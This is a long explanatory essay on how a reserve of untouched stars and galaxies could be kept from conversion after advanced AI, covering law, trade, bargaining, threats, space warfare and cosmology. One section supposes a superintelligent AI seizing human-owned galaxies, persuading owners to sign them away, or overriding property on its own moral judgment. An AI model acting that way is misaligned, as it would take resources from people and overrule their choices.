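The most developed plan for tradable claims in space accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan, described in the epilogue and a supplement on space governance, would distribute claims on space resources widely and let people trade them for assets on Earth. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team left this out of the main text because they worried that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

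The plan predicts that some people would buy up others' galaxies, so existing wealth would shape who owned the cosmos, and it presents this as a tolerable drawback. It suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing the resources in instalments.

The rich might not be able to buy most of the claims at first. If everybody had an equal share, the number of galaxies for sale would be enormous compared with the money available to buy them. Buyers with a tenth of the world's wealth to spend could get a tenth of the galaxies at $25,000 each. To get half with the same money, they would need to find people willing to sell at $5,000 each. Buying at such low prices would also be risky, because whoever held power a thousand years later might declare the sales unfair and cancel them.

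A waiting period would help with the problems Russians had, because people would have time to learn what their claims were worth and would be less likely to sell to pay for food. It would not remove differences in patience, so if one owner discounts at 1% and another at 2%, a century's wait only delays concentration by a century. The ban also has to cover promises to sell when the wait is over, or buyers will get people to sign them on the first day.

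The United States once tried a waiting period of this kind. In 1887 Congress began dividing Native American reservations into individual plots, which the new owners could not sell for 25 years. In 1906 it let officials lift the restriction early for owners they judged competent, and many of those owners soon lost their land through sales, unpaid taxes or fraud. By 1934 about 27 million acres, or two thirds of the land allotted to individuals, had passed out of Native American ownership. This happened partly because the government that imposed the wait could also shorten it. A faction that wanted to buy the reserve would have a strong reason to lobby for a shorter wait too.

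### Shares that nobody may sell

A critic of *AI 2040* proposed in July 2026 that nobody should be able to sell their share of space. The ban would also cover indirect transfers, such as using a share as collateral for a loan or leasing it for a thousand years. The critic is concerned about inequality, because a person with a thousand galaxies could keep their mind running for about a thousand times as long as a person with one, whereas extra mansions soon stop being worth much. People who sold their shares might therefore be selling most of their future lives, and the law already stops people from selling their organs or signing away their Social Security benefits.

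The lawyers Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the standard theory of such bans in 1972, distinguishing three ways of protecting what somebody owns. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must pay a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take it without the owner's consent if they pay compensation set by a court or another body. Under a rule of inalienability, the owner can't sell it even to a willing buyer.

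Calabresi and Melamed gave several reasons why a society might want inalienability. People may later regret a sale, or may want to protect themselves from their own future weakness. A sale can also harm outsiders. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbors could in principle pay him not to, but if there are enough of them, each will wait for the others to pay. Harm to outsiders seems the best argument for banning the sale of parts of a reserve. Everyone who cares whether the reserve survives is in the same position as the neighbors, including people who haven't been born, and they have no practical way to outbid the faction.

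In 1985 the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out that inalienability can be partial. The law can separately restrict who may own something, what they may do with it, and whether they may sell it or only give it away. For a reserve, the restriction on use is probably the most important. A faction could convert a star without owning it, by paying the owner to fill the star's orbit with hedonium. A ban on sale alone wouldn't prevent this, and an owner could evade that ban by giving the star away and receiving a generous gift in return.

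One objection to banning sales is that it blocks trades that would make both sides better off. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a paper defending markets and democracy for the far future, argues that the usual case for markets should largely survive AI and space settlement, because markets would still bring together scattered information, move resources to better uses and reward innovation. For example, a family that moves to another star would want to sell its old one, and an owner with a good plan but no capital would want to borrow.

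Restrictions on selling or mortgaging land can cause large losses for its owners. Some of the Native American land that Congress divided up remained in government trust, so its owners could not freely sell or mortgage it. The economists Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck estimated in 1992 that individually owned trust land produced 30–40% less farm output per acre than land with ordinary title. Although it hurt the owners economically, the restriction on sale did protect Native American ownership.

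A ban on trading portions of a reserve would prevent few useful trades in an untouched reserve, which isn't supposed to produce anything, but many more in an inhabited one. Letting inhabitants swap portions of equal mass and energy would recover some of the benefit of trade without letting anyone accumulate a larger share, although somebody would have to judge whether two portions were equal.

### Whether property would survive superintelligence

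All of this assumes that legal title to a star would be respected, which many people who think about advanced AI doubt. They point out that property rights are entries in government databases, and that the entries count only because somebody powerful enforces them. The Spanish had better weapons than the Aztecs and took their gold. A superintelligent AI that wanted the galaxies for itself would have no more reason to respect a human's claim than people have to respect a dog's claim to a tree it has marked. It might not even need to break the law, since it could probably persuade the owners to sign their property away.

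Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs would often have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take everything in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own, worth roughly a trillion dollars, and would easily win if it came to a fight. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because everyone else would then wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to rob humans. He wants to give AIs the right to earn wages and own things so that they have something to lose.

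As evidence, he cites Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. He says in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, which is about his argument, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures weren't the only cause of the decline, but Lenin did retreat from the policy.

Assadi says his argument fails if a single AI could defeat everybody else, because it would have nobody to frighten by stealing. It also fails if AIs could coordinate perfectly, because they wouldn't need property rights, which exist to solve coordination problems. He therefore assumes that AI will develop gradually, with many different systems working alongside humans, and gives only a 5–10% chance to a feedback loop in which AI software rapidly improves itself. The AI Futures Project is much more worried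 about such a loop. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments hadn't intervened.

He also gives a counterexample to his own view. Tasmania's people had been cut off from Australia for about 12,000 years when Europeans arrived around 1800, and had lost much of their technology. They had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. The settlers killed many of them, removed the survivors and took everything. Assadi concludes that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs.

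The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised what seems to be the strongest objection. If AIs did all the useful work, they could agree to expropriate everyone who produces nothing, including humans. A productive AI wouldn't have to worry about being next, because the others would still want its work.

Assadi replied that the productive AIs won't be productive forever. If there were three generations of AI, each more capable than the last, the oldest might still do some work but could expect newer systems to replace it. It would then live off its savings, as the humans already do, so it would be foolish to help establish a rule that the useless lose their property. Assadi also asked why, if upgrades could keep AIs useful forever, they couldn't do the same for humans. Filan thought AIs would probably be easier to upgrade, partly because engineers can inspect them more closely than a human brain.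 Assadi suggested that digital copies of human brains should have the same advantage.

Assadi's reply is good if most AIs expect to become obsolete and can't be sure that the rule will spare them. History suggests that a clear enough boundary can remove that fear. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed about 800 English monasteries and took their land. Landowners who weren't monks could see that their own property was safe. Many of them bought the monastic land, which gave their families a strong reason to defend the new arrangement.

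An untouched reserve resembles a monastery in ways that could invite seizure. It is large, has visible boundaries, and produces nothing valued by a faction that wants to convert it. The faction could promise to take only the matter the founders set aside, and owners with no stake in the reserve might believe the promise and hope for a share.

Property could also end more gently if well-aligned superintelligences ruled like benevolent gods and evened out wealth. Alexander considers this possibility in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, but he isn't optimistic about it, because AI companies would have to tell their systems to use their own moral judgment. If companies instead train AIs to follow the law, ordinary ownership might well carry over into the new economy, and a reserve would be safer. An AI that overrode property rights for moral reasons might decide that morality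 required converting the reserve, like the AI in Bostrom's thought experiment.

If Assadi is right about why property lasts, founders should make seizing the reserve look like seizing everybody's savings. That is a reason to give its holders the same kind of title as everyone else, but ordinary title can be sold, so a faction could buy the reserve. Making the shares inalienable would prevent such a sale, but it would also set the reserve apart from other property, and a faction could then take it without alarming other owners. One compromise would be to put the same permanent restriction on an eighth of every owner's holdings, so that nobody could abolish it without affecting everyone's property. However, the owners could all agree to lift the restriction, since each would gain the use of the restricted eighth.

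## Bargains that give every side a reason to keep the reserve

If all the owners of a reserve would gain by opening it, they will probably do so eventually. A bargain could change this by making each side better off while the reserve stays intact. Economists call this a self-enforcing agreement. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) gave the basic rule that a party stops cooperating if and only if what it gains by stopping now exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. No court decides whether anyone has cheated. In a 1987 book chapter with the same title, Telser added that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement once it discovers the violation.

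Ending the agreement can't undo a conversion, so the reserve's supporters need to be supplying something that the faction will still want afterwards.

### What each side could offer

The reserve's supporters could offer a converting faction most of the universe. Under Bostrom's compromise, the faction would get a hundred billion galaxies and give up one. The supporters could also help the faction convert them, by sharing ships or research on consciousness, and promise to leave its defenseless hedonium alone. In return, the supporters would keep the reserve and avoid a war. They might also learn from the faction's results whether hedonium feels anything, without risking their own galaxy.

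MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss trades like this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them despite owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much. Similarly, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

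Cleo Nardo's essay *Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing the whole universe this way. Everyday values, such as raising children or preserving holy sites, would get the resources near Earth. "Exotic" values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, would get distant galaxies and the far future. In Nardo's example, the everyday side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the exotic side does the reverse. Splitting both kinds equally gives each side 50.5, but letting each take the kind it prefers gives each side 100. The exotic side would still gain by converting Earth, but its total would rise only from 100 to 101.

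Nardo gives this outcome only about a 5% chance, the product of four estimates: a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most, a 50% chance that the two kinds of values have similar influence at the time, a 45% chance that they still want different things, and a 30% chance that the division lasts. The last estimate is the lowest because people who come to care about a resource they once gave up may try to take it back.

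One reader objected that some ideals conflict no matter how far apart people pursue them. For example, someone who thinks nature is full of terrible suffering will object to a wilderness in any galaxy. Nardo replied that such people usually care about scale, so they would worry far more about the distant galaxies than about Earth. That is a reasonable answer for a small reserve, but a reserve of seven eighths of everything could also contain enormous suffering.

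Trade also works badly between views that value resources linearly and don't discount the future, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. If one side wants as much hedonium as possible and the other wants as much wilderness as possible, every galaxy matters to both, and neither can give one up without losing something it values highly. Two sides can sometimes share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might build a society that has both. But an untouched reserve can't be shared this way, because any part that is converted is no longer untouched.

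Groups whose views seem similar may have even less to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who agree that worship is supremely important but worship different gods. Factions that disagree about how to make hedonium would be in a similar position. This might help the guardians, since each faction could prefer leaving the reserve unconverted to letting it strengthen a rival.

### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

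Fin Moorhouse argues in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that some deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning a decisive advantage from AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources, the gamble is worth the same to it as 100 units for certain. Both would much prefer a deal that gives them 5,000 each. Once one country has pulled ahead, it no longer has a reason to agree.

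A converting faction might not find this attractive. If it values resources linearly, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to it, slightly more than the 5,000 on offer. It would accept half only if competing for the whole would use up resources or be dangerous.

Moorhouse also suggests deals that depend on later discoveries, such as which theory of consciousness survives much more reflection. The faction and the supporters could choose an AI arbiter that both trust. If the arbiter concludes that hedonium feels pleasure, the faction gets half the reserve. If it concludes the opposite, the faction adds the same amount to the reserve from its own holdings. Both sides could like this deal, because the faction cares most about owning matter if hedonium feels pleasure, and the supporters care most if it doesn't. But the losing side would have a strong reason to back out, and either side might find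 it easier to take control of the arbiter than to seize the reserve.

Early bargains can also be foolish, so Moorhouse suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10% of their future share. This limit would help people who might regret their promises, but it would make it harder to bind a faction to leave a large reserve alone.

### Who pays for the reserve

People may fail to create a reserve even if they all want one. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, 2026) analyzes this kind of problem. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally.

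In their main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", a stand-in for something everybody values. Each owner values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, and cares nothing for anyone else's simulations. Without an agreement, they all make simulations. If they all agree to make consensium, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of consensium, each worth a thousandth as much to them, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

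A reserve could be a good of this kind if most owners valued it. Suppose they value wilderness as much as the owners in the example value consensium, and each leaves an eighth of their galaxy alone. Each then gives up an eighth of a galaxy of simulations and gets wilderness they value as much as 125 galaxies of simulations. But an owner who quietly uses their reserved eighth gains a thousand times as much as they lose, because nearly all the wilderness is in other owners' galaxies. So every owner wants the reserve to exist but would prefer that only the others set aside space for it.

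A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would prevent free-riding, but one person could block it by refusing. Davidson and colleagues therefore model a contract that needs 90% of people to sign. With 1,000 people who value a dollar of consensium at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves, it succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.001%, the chance of success is about 0.001%, although each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900. People might also alter their own minds to stop caring about consensium, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it.

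Taxation seems to them the best way to fund a reserve, but a government that can tax everyone for it can probably also open it to conversion. Small reserves may not need taxes, because one rich owner who wanted a reserve badly enough could provide it alone.

The authors are also hopeful that people might contribute without any enforcement. If the universe contains huge numbers of agents who reason alike, your decision to contribute is evidence that the others are contributing too. On some theories of rational choice, that is a good reason to contribute, even though you don't cause anyone else to do so. This would discourage free-riding, but only among people who accept the reasoning.

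The same cooperation could destroy a reserve. The paper suggests hedonium as one possible form of consensium, and it mentions nature preserves across large parts of space as something worthless that people might coordinate to create. If most people valued hedonium a little more than wilderness, they would all gain by agreeing to convert the reserve. Holding resources in reserve has broader appeal, because anyone unsure about their best use has a reason to keep the choice open. A faction that is already certain has no such reason, so the others would have to offer it something in return for its agreement.

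### Punishment that arrives two million years late

A deal is also harder to sustain if cheating takes a long time to discover. Suppose a party receives *c* a year while it keeps the deal and *d* a year while it cheats unnoticed. After the other side finds out and stops cooperating for good, it receives *p* a year, which is less than *c*. Let *δ* be the yearly discount factor, the weight the party gives to next year compared with this one, and let *k* be the number of years before detection. Keeping the deal is then worth as much as a steady *c* a year, and cheating is worth as much as a steady (1 − *δ*ᵏ)*d* + *δ*ᵏ*p*. Keeping it pays when

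*δ*ᵏ ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*).

If *d* is 5, *c* is 3 and *p* is 1, the right-hand side is one half. The table shows the highest yearly discount rate, 1 − *δ*, at which the party would still keep the deal.

| Time before detection | Highest yearly discount rate |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% |
| 10 years | 6.7% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| 100,000 years | 7 in a million |
| 2 million years | 3.5 in 10 million |

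A party that discounts the future at 1% a year would keep this deal only if the other side could catch it cheating within about 69 years. Even a perfectly patient civilization would discount the future if it had a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying out or ceasing to care about the deal. If catching it took two million years, that risk would be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

Forethought's essay on guardian AIs gives an example with a delay of this length. Earl, on Earth, agrees to spend resources on hedonium. In return, Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. From space, computers running hedonium probably look much like computers running copies of Earl, so Earl may never be sure that Andy is keeping his side. If Andy cheats and Earl finds out, the news arrives two million years later, and Earl has been making hedonium all that time. Andy's other trading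 partners may take even longer to hear. With the payoffs above, Andy should keep his word only if his yearly discount rate is below 3.5 in 10 million. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) puts the light's journey at 2.5 million years, which would lower the limit to 2.8 in 10 million.

Suppose Andy's side of the bargain is to leave part of Andromeda unconverted. Earl could check this more easily, since an untouched star keeps shining normally and it would be hard to hide the conversion of a billion of them. But he would see the stars as they were two million years earlier. If he saw that Andy had converted them, he could stop making hedonium for Andy but couldn't restore the stars.

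A more generous offer would help a little. In Nardo's example, the exotic side gets 100 by keeping the deal and 101 by cheating. If the punishment is a return to the equal split, worth 50.5, the highest discount rate that sustains the deal over a two-million-year delay rises to about 2 in a million per year. That is less than six times the previous limit, even though cheating now gains the exotic side only 1%. The limit depends on the logarithm of the payoffs but falls in proportion to the delay, so bargains between neighbors are far easier to sustain than bargains between galaxies. Forethought's solution is to have AI systems enforce contracts locally.

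Neighbors could, for example, give the faction a few more stars each century as long as the reserve remained intact, so that the faction would lose future stars by converting it. But the neighbors would eventually run out of stars to give, and if both sides could predict the last transfer, the deal might collapse well before then. A service that never ends, such as helping to protect the faction's hedonium, would avoid this problem.

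Ending cooperation permanently is also risky when the evidence is unclear. If inspectors have a one-in-a-million chance each year of wrongly detecting cheating, they will more likely than not end the bargain by mistake within 700,000 years. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical test that can keep the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the bargain lasts. It still catches significant cheating in finite time, but only if the cheat behaves the same way in every round. The paper also describes a test that examines the evidence in batches, which works against cheats who vary their behavior but can't limit the total risk of a false alarm.

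### Threats against the guardians

A faction might use threats instead of offers. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he would probably prefer that she had never existed.

The guardians of a reserve full of people and animals could be easy to extort in the same way. A faction could build a machine that nobody, including the faction, could switch off, and that would fill a galaxy with suffering unless the guardians opened the reserve. Such threats could do enormous harm even if factions rarely carried them out. On many moral views, suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, so a small share of resources used to carry out threats could cancel much of the good done with the rest.

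A threat can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary bargain. A faction that truly wants the reserve for hedonium gives something up when it accepts compensation to stay away. Another faction might pretend to want the reserve only to get the compensation. If the guardians can't tell the two apart, more factions will pretend.

They could resolve never to give in. A faction that believed them would have no reason to make the threat, but one that doubted them, or had already committed to carrying it out, might do so. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a similar danger. Two AIs could each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource before either learned that the other had done the same. The successors couldn't back down, and they might fight because their demands added up to 120%.

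The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two ways to make failed bargaining less harmful. One is a surrogate goal, a decoy that an agent's successor cares about slightly more than the agent's real goal. The guardians could have an AI negotiate for them that cared intensely about a particular statue on an empty moon. A faction would then threaten the statue, and if the bargaining failed, only the statue would be lost. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes work on giving such goals to agents built from language models, using the example of an agent that cares about preventing people from burning money.

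The decoy works only if the faction believes that the AI cares about the statue. Otherwise, the faction will go back to threatening animals. The decoy also doesn't make the guardians harder to extort. It is supposed to leave their concessions unchanged, so if they would have opened the reserve to save the animals, the AI will open it to save the statue. Threats might even become more common, because blowing up a statue takes far fewer resources than filling a galaxy with suffering.

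The other proposal is simulated conflict, in which the two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the fight and accept its result. This would spare the people who would have died in a war. However, the guardians would still lose the reserve if they lost the simulation, and the losing side would need some reason to honor the result.

A legal system that banned threats would be better, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that rival groups would agree to one or that it would last. The guardians could also make themselves less able to give in. If opening the reserve required the consent of five of the nine guardians, a faction couldn't open it by intimidating just one, though it could still threaten all nine at once.

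## Distance, defence and the physical upkeep of a reserve

Law, ownership and bargains depend on people's choices, but distance could protect a reserve even from a faction that respected none of them, because the faction would have to cross space to take it. How well this works depends on whether space has defence dominance, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. On Earth, such advantages have been temporary. MacAskill, in Forethought's essay on lock-in escape velocity, notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. But he thinks defenders might keep their advantage indefinitely if they still had it once a civilization had invented nearly everything.

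### Attacking across millions of light-years

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a civilization that uses all of the galaxy's energy and has nothing left to invent. Rob Wiblin retold the argument in a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

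Lasers, one of the attacker's three main weapons, give no warning because the first light to arrive is the attack. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict where a star will be after those 5 million years, but not where a habitat that changes course at random will be.

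Missiles moving at nearly the speed of light can steer towards a moving target, but the defender may see them coming. The defender only needs to blind a missile and push it slightly off course, not destroy it, because the missile will then almost certainly hit nothing.

Invading ships must carry fuel to brake on approach, and their exhaust points at the defenders for thousands of years, which makes a surprise attack difficult. Any ships that survive face defenders supplied by a whole galaxy's industry, while their own supplies are millions of years' travel away.

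Distance gives a reserve more warning of an attack. If a missile travels *d* light-years at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the light from its launch arrives *d*(1/*v* − 1) years before the missile does.

| Distance | Age of a laser's targeting information | Warning of a missile at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 light-years (neighboring stars) | 10 years | 7 months | 18 days |
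| 100,000 light-years (across the Milky Way) | 200,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Millidge thinks defenders have a strong advantage between galaxies but only a small one between neighboring stars.

Millidge assumes that mirrors thousands of kilometres wide could focus a beam from Andromeda on a target a few hundred kilometres across. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out that light spreads too much for this. Visible light from a 5,000-kilometre mirror would spread over a circle nearly 6 million kilometres wide. The attack might still work, though. If lasers from many stars overlapped in that circle with a combined 10³⁵ watts, the power Millidge assumes, Earth would absorb enough energy to blow it apart within about ten minutes.

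The critique also objects that deflecting a missile takes more than a nudge, and estimates 10²⁰ joules for a million-tonne missile detected one light-hour away. The true figure is probably about ten times higher, because a missile at 90% of light speed would be only 400 seconds away when the defender first saw it, not the 4,000 that the critique assumes. But the attacker would have used about 10²⁶ joules to accelerate the missile, roughly 100,000 times the corrected figure. The critique accepts that defenders probably have the advantage between galaxies.

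If so, an attacker would usually use more resources in the war than it could gain. Wiblin's example is an AI that wants only paperclips, which would end up with more of them by staying in its own galaxy. A faction that wants as much hedonium as possible would also do better by staying home. The exception is an attacker that hates what the other side is doing. A faction that believed the reserve's wild animals were suffering terribly might fight to stop it even if the war used more resources than it gained, although Wiblin thinks even this kind of attacker could often get what it wants with fewer resources by negotiating.

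### How attackers could still win

Millidge assumes the two sides are about equally strong, but the guardians of an untouched reserve would probably fall behind a faction that developed its own resources.

Branwen (2009), in *Colder wars*, argues that space favors surprise attacks. They can come from any direction, nobody can build fortifications against them, and the victims may never find out who sent the asteroid that destroyed their planet. Millidge agrees that planets and stars are easy targets. He would have defenders dismantle their stars and store the hydrogen in billions of randomly moving habitats. A reserve broken up this way would be very hard to hit, but it would no longer be a wilderness. The guardians could instead scatter their own bases and leave the stars alone, since a faction that wanted to convert the stars would have little reason to fire on the stars themselves.

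Self-replicating probes may be a bigger danger than bombardment because launching them takes so little energy that an attempt could be worthwhile even with a tiny chance of success. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's output over a few minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. If a faction sent a trillion probes and the guardians stopped all but one in a billion, a thousand would get through. If just one of them doubled its numbers every year, it would have about a trillion descendants after 40 years. Millidge expects a well-prepared civilization to notice any unusual use of matter or energy in its galaxy, but an untouched reserve may have nobody there to notice.

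Some attacks might destroy everything. Physicists can't rule out that empty space is unstable and that a violent enough event could tip it into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light, with no warning and no known defence. A faction couldn't gain a galaxy this way, but it could threaten to trigger the change.

### A faction already inside

Defence dominance favors whoever holds the territory, whether or not they have a right to it. Once a faction controls a star system inside the reserve, the guardians have to attack to retake it. If the guardians of an entire galaxy come to favor conversion, the founders' allies in other galaxies probably can't stop them.

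A faction inside the reserve would also be much closer to its targets. It would aim its lasers using information years or centuries old instead of millions of years old, and Millidge thinks the two sides in a divided galaxy would be much more evenly matched.

He leaves espionage, hacking and the spread of ideas out of his analysis, though he expects defenders to win at hacking in the long run. A faction could try all three without sending any ships, and it would need only a transmitter to broadcast its case for conversion to every guardian in the reserve. Strong defences against outsiders make the guardians' loyalty more important, because nobody else could take the reserve back if the guardians betrayed it.

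### Galaxies that drift out of reach

The expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues, galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together will end up so far apart that even light can't cross between them. Each group of galaxies will become an "island universe", in the words of *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017).

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, the farthest of them now 16.5 billion light-years away. About three galaxies pass out of reach every year. A civilization that waited 50 million years before setting out would lose about 1% of these galaxies, and one that waited a billion years would lose about 20%. After about 150 billion years, a civilization starting from here could reach only the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and the 54 galaxies bound to it. Other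 groups will become isolated at around the same time.

No outsider could then take a reserve in another group. Even a collapse of empty space couldn't reach it, since the collapse would travel no faster than light. But Bostrom's preserve, the Milky Way, will merge with Andromeda, so the founders would have to reserve the whole Local Group to isolate it. Advocates of conversion would lose only about one in every 360 million galaxies within reach.

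Isolation is also far in the future. For a 90% chance of lasting 150 billion years, a reserve would need a constant hazard rate below about 1 in 1.4 trillion per year.

A faction might empty the reserve before then. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, argues that an advanced civilization would enclose distant stars and use the stars' energy to move them closer before they passed out of reach. It could gather stars from up to about 100 million light-years away, and might increase the energy available to it several thousandfold. *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) suggests that advanced civilizations will move to rich clusters of galaxies, which hold the most matter bound by gravity. Founders might therefore do better to put a reserve in a small, poor group of galaxies that nobody else wants.

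Isolation would also keep out the reserve's rightful owners. Ord points out that nothing can travel more than halfway to the edge of the reachable region and still come back. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so about seven eighths of the galaxies within reach are too far away for any ship or message to return. The founders could send guardians to these galaxies but would never learn what the guardians did.

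The founders could keep sending instructions to a galaxy at the halfway mark for about 12 billion years. After that, nobody outside could intervene if the guardians converted the reserve or its inhabitants enslaved one another. Only those inside could revise the reserve's terms, even if the founders had chosen them badly.

Many isolated reserves would help, because no conqueror could take them all. If 44 groups each had a one in ten chance of keeping their reserve, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one reserve survived would be 99%. The chances would not be independent if the guardians were identical.

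All of this assumes that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that his limits may not hold if it doesn't. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports signs that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, changes over time. But according to *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (Space Daily, 2026), another result this year moved part of the evidence back towards the standard theory, in which dark energy stays constant. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions a remote possibility that the universe will stop expanding and collapse. That would eventually bring every surviving faction back within reach of the reserve, so founders shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

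### Stars that burn with nobody using them

A reserve loses energy even if nobody attacks it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) laments that suns are "illuminating and heating empty rooms" while the universe's usable energy runs down.

Ord puts the Milky Way's output at 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Fusion turns about 0.7% of hydrogen's mass into energy, so the galaxy's stars must fuse about one Sun's mass of hydrogen a year. If the stars have a total mass of 50 billion Suns and are 70% hydrogen, they use up about 3% of their hydrogen every billion years.

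A star with ten times the Sun's mass lasts only a few tens of millions of years, the Sun will last about 10 billion in total, and the smallest red dwarfs will last for trillions. An inhabited reserve may become too hostile for life long before its star runs out of fuel. The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make Earth too hot for most life in roughly a billion years unless somebody moves or shades the planet.

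A reserve of matter, unlike a reserve of starlight, hardly shrinks as stars burn. Stars contain less than a tenth of the universe's ordinary matter, according to *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), and most of the rest is thin gas that isn't burning. The matter in a star keeps more than 99% of its original mass after the star burns out. A civilization that could get energy from matter in other ways, perhaps by dropping it into black holes, would therefore lose little by letting the stars burn.

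Guardians could also store a star's fuel by surrounding the star with collectors, using its light to lift gas from its surface, and gathering the gas into balls too small to ignite. The Sun's gas would make about a thousand balls the size of Jupiter. Lifting it all against the Sun's gravity would take as much energy as the Sun gives out in about 50 million years, but this is less than a thousandth of the energy its hydrogen could release.

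However, a faction could use the same equipment for conversion. The hydrogen would already be extracted, the power supply running and a workforce in place. In an untouched system, the faction would have to set all this up first, which would give the guardians time to notice.

Storage would save about 3% of the fuel over a billion years. For founders who value the reserve in proportion to its energy, storage is worthwhile over that period only if it raises the chance of losing the whole reserve by less than about three percentage points. Bostrom makes a similar comparison for space settlement. He thinks cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

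Nobody can estimate the risk to a reserve over a billion years precisely enough to be sure that storage is worth it, so guardians should probably leave most stars alone at first. They could start storage with the small minority of very bright stars that produce much of the galaxy's light, and keep industry out of every other system. The case for storage gets stronger over tens of billions of years, as Sun-like stars die.

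### Whether guardians have to move in

An empty reserve has no defender, so any advantage of defence over attack would go to whoever got there first. Suppose the founders declared Andromeda a reserve and watched it from the Milky Way. They would see intruders arrive 2.5 million years after it happened, and a force sent at 90% of light speed would take another 2.8 million years to get there, so the intruders would have 5.3 million years to prepare. For a star five light-years away, the total delay would be about 11 years, so guardians might be able to protect a small reserve nearby without living in it.

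They could also settle only the edge of a reserve. In a spherical reserve with a radius of 10,000 light-years, a settled shell 100 light-years thick would take up about 3% of its volume. Guardians in the shell could meet intruders on the way in, but if a probe slipped past them and began building at the center, they wouldn't see it for nearly 10,000 years. To watch the whole reserve, they would need at least a small station, probably run by AI, in almost every star system.

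Founders who want to do this have to reach the stars before a faction does. Carl Shulman argues that caring about what happens after settlement would barely slow them down. He imagines a race between Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with rich, happy lives, and Locusts, who only want to spread as fast as possible. Both need probes that carry an AI, star maps and extensive engineering knowledge. Adding instructions about what to do with the stars later might increase this data by a billionth and slow a probe by perhaps a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days. The expansion of space limits how far probes can go, so this gap could not keep growing until it mattered.

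Shulman suggests that probes could obey orders that arrive later, so founders could settle everything within reach as a reserve before deciding how to use it.

That would greatly reduce the losses from waiting. The civilization in the earlier example, which is 90% sure conversion is right and has far more at stake if it is, can accept losing only about one part in nine thousand of the total value. If it stays at home, it will lose that much to the expansion of space in about 550,000 years. If it has already sent probes everywhere, its main loss is the fuel that stars burn, and it can wait nearly 4 million years.

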